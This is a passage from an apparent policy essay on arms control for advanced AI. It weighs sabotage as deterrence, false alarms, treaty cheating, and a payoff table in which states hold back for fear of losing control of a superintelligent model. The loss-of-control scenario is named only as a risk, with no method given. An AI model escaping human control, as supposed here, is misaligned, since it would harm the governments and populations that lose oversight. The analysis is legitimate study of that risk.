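The idea assumes that some level of capability is decisive. In the earlier example of such a threshold, breaking a limit was worthwhile if the chance of success was better than one in six. Suppose a state has a 40 percent chance of reaching that level if nobody interferes. If sabotage stops half of such attempts, the chance falls to 20 percent, which is still above one in six, so the state tries. If sabotage stops two-thirds, the chance falls to about 13 percent and the state is better off holding back. Physical damage from an attack would discourage the state further.

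Fear of reprisal seems to have helped keep gas off European battlefields in the Second World War, but an army could retaliate after the first gas attack, while sabotage of an AI project has to succeed before the model is finished. Stuxnet is a closer precedent because it damaged a programme still under way, but Iran kept enriching uranium afterwards.

Spies would have to do the checking, and false alarms could be dangerous. Suppose a rival carries out 20 large training runs a year, none of them a bid for dominance, and an intelligence service has about a 5 percent chance of wrongly raising the alarm over each one. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then about 64 percent. Disrupting a computer as a first response is less risky than bombing a data centre, but the victim may retaliate either way. Reliable declarations of the kind Daley describes would reduce such mistakes, so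 a threat of sabotage may work better alongside monitoring than in place of it.

### Cheating and a general technology

Papers from the National Institute for Public Policy object to arms control for AI on the grounds that rivals will cheat and that AI is a general technology rather than a particular weapon. The record of past limits gives both objections some support. The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons, and Russia developed a missile that broke the 1987 agreement. A country that keeps its word while its rival cheats may be worse off than with no agreement, because it slows down believing its rival has too.

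The risk of cheating is a much stronger objection to a deep cap than to a promise about use or a warning channel. If China secretly trained a much better model during a five-year pause, the United States might not be able to catch up. By contrast, if China secretly let a computer order a military operation, the United States would lose little by keeping its own officers involved until it found out.

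AI's range of uses is a harder problem. AI seems to belong in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", where agreements usually fail. A hospital, a bank and an air force can all use the same AI model, so a limit on AI in general would restrict far more civilian activity than a limit on missiles.

Supporters of a cap can reply that they want to limit only the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford, and that hospitals could keep using existing models. This narrows the objection, but inspectors could still measure only the size of a run, not its purpose. Hospitals would also lose whatever better models could have done for them, and that loss would grow each year the cap lasted.

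### If both sides fear losing control

Governments may find building a superintelligent system less attractive if they fear it could escape their control, just as the risk of harming themselves made destructive satellite tests and germ weapons less attractive. Critics of limits usually assume instead that more capability is worth more to whoever has it.

Suppose a more capable model would give its owner a military advantage worth 10, at its rival's expense. Losing control of the model would harm each country by 1,000. The chance of that is 2 percent if one country builds it and only 2.5 percent if both do, because similar models would often fail in similar ways. The table gives the result for one country.

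| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Country stops** | 0 | −30 |
| **Country builds** | −10 | −25 |

The country does better by building if its rival builds, and by stopping if its rival stops. In the second case, building would bring an advantage of 10 but an expected loss of 20. Neither country then wants to cheat on an agreement to stop, even though each would race without one. Each still needs reassurance that the other has stopped, but they need less monitoring than they would if cheating were to their advantage.

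The result depends on what both governments believe. If one of them puts the risk from building alone at 0.5 percent, it expects to lose only 5 and gain 10, so it will cheat. The agreement can then fail even if the other government thinks the risk is much higher.

There are some signs of shared fear. Xi has publicly called for human control, the White House agreed to an incident channel, and OpenAI's leaders have said they would give up superintelligence to keep control. None of these statements has yet required much sacrifice. Governments could see satellite debris on radar, but they must rely mostly on forecasts and laboratory tests to judge how likely they are to lose control of a future model. Reports through the incident channel could give both governments some of the same evidence, if they agree on what counts as an incident and are willing to admit to one.
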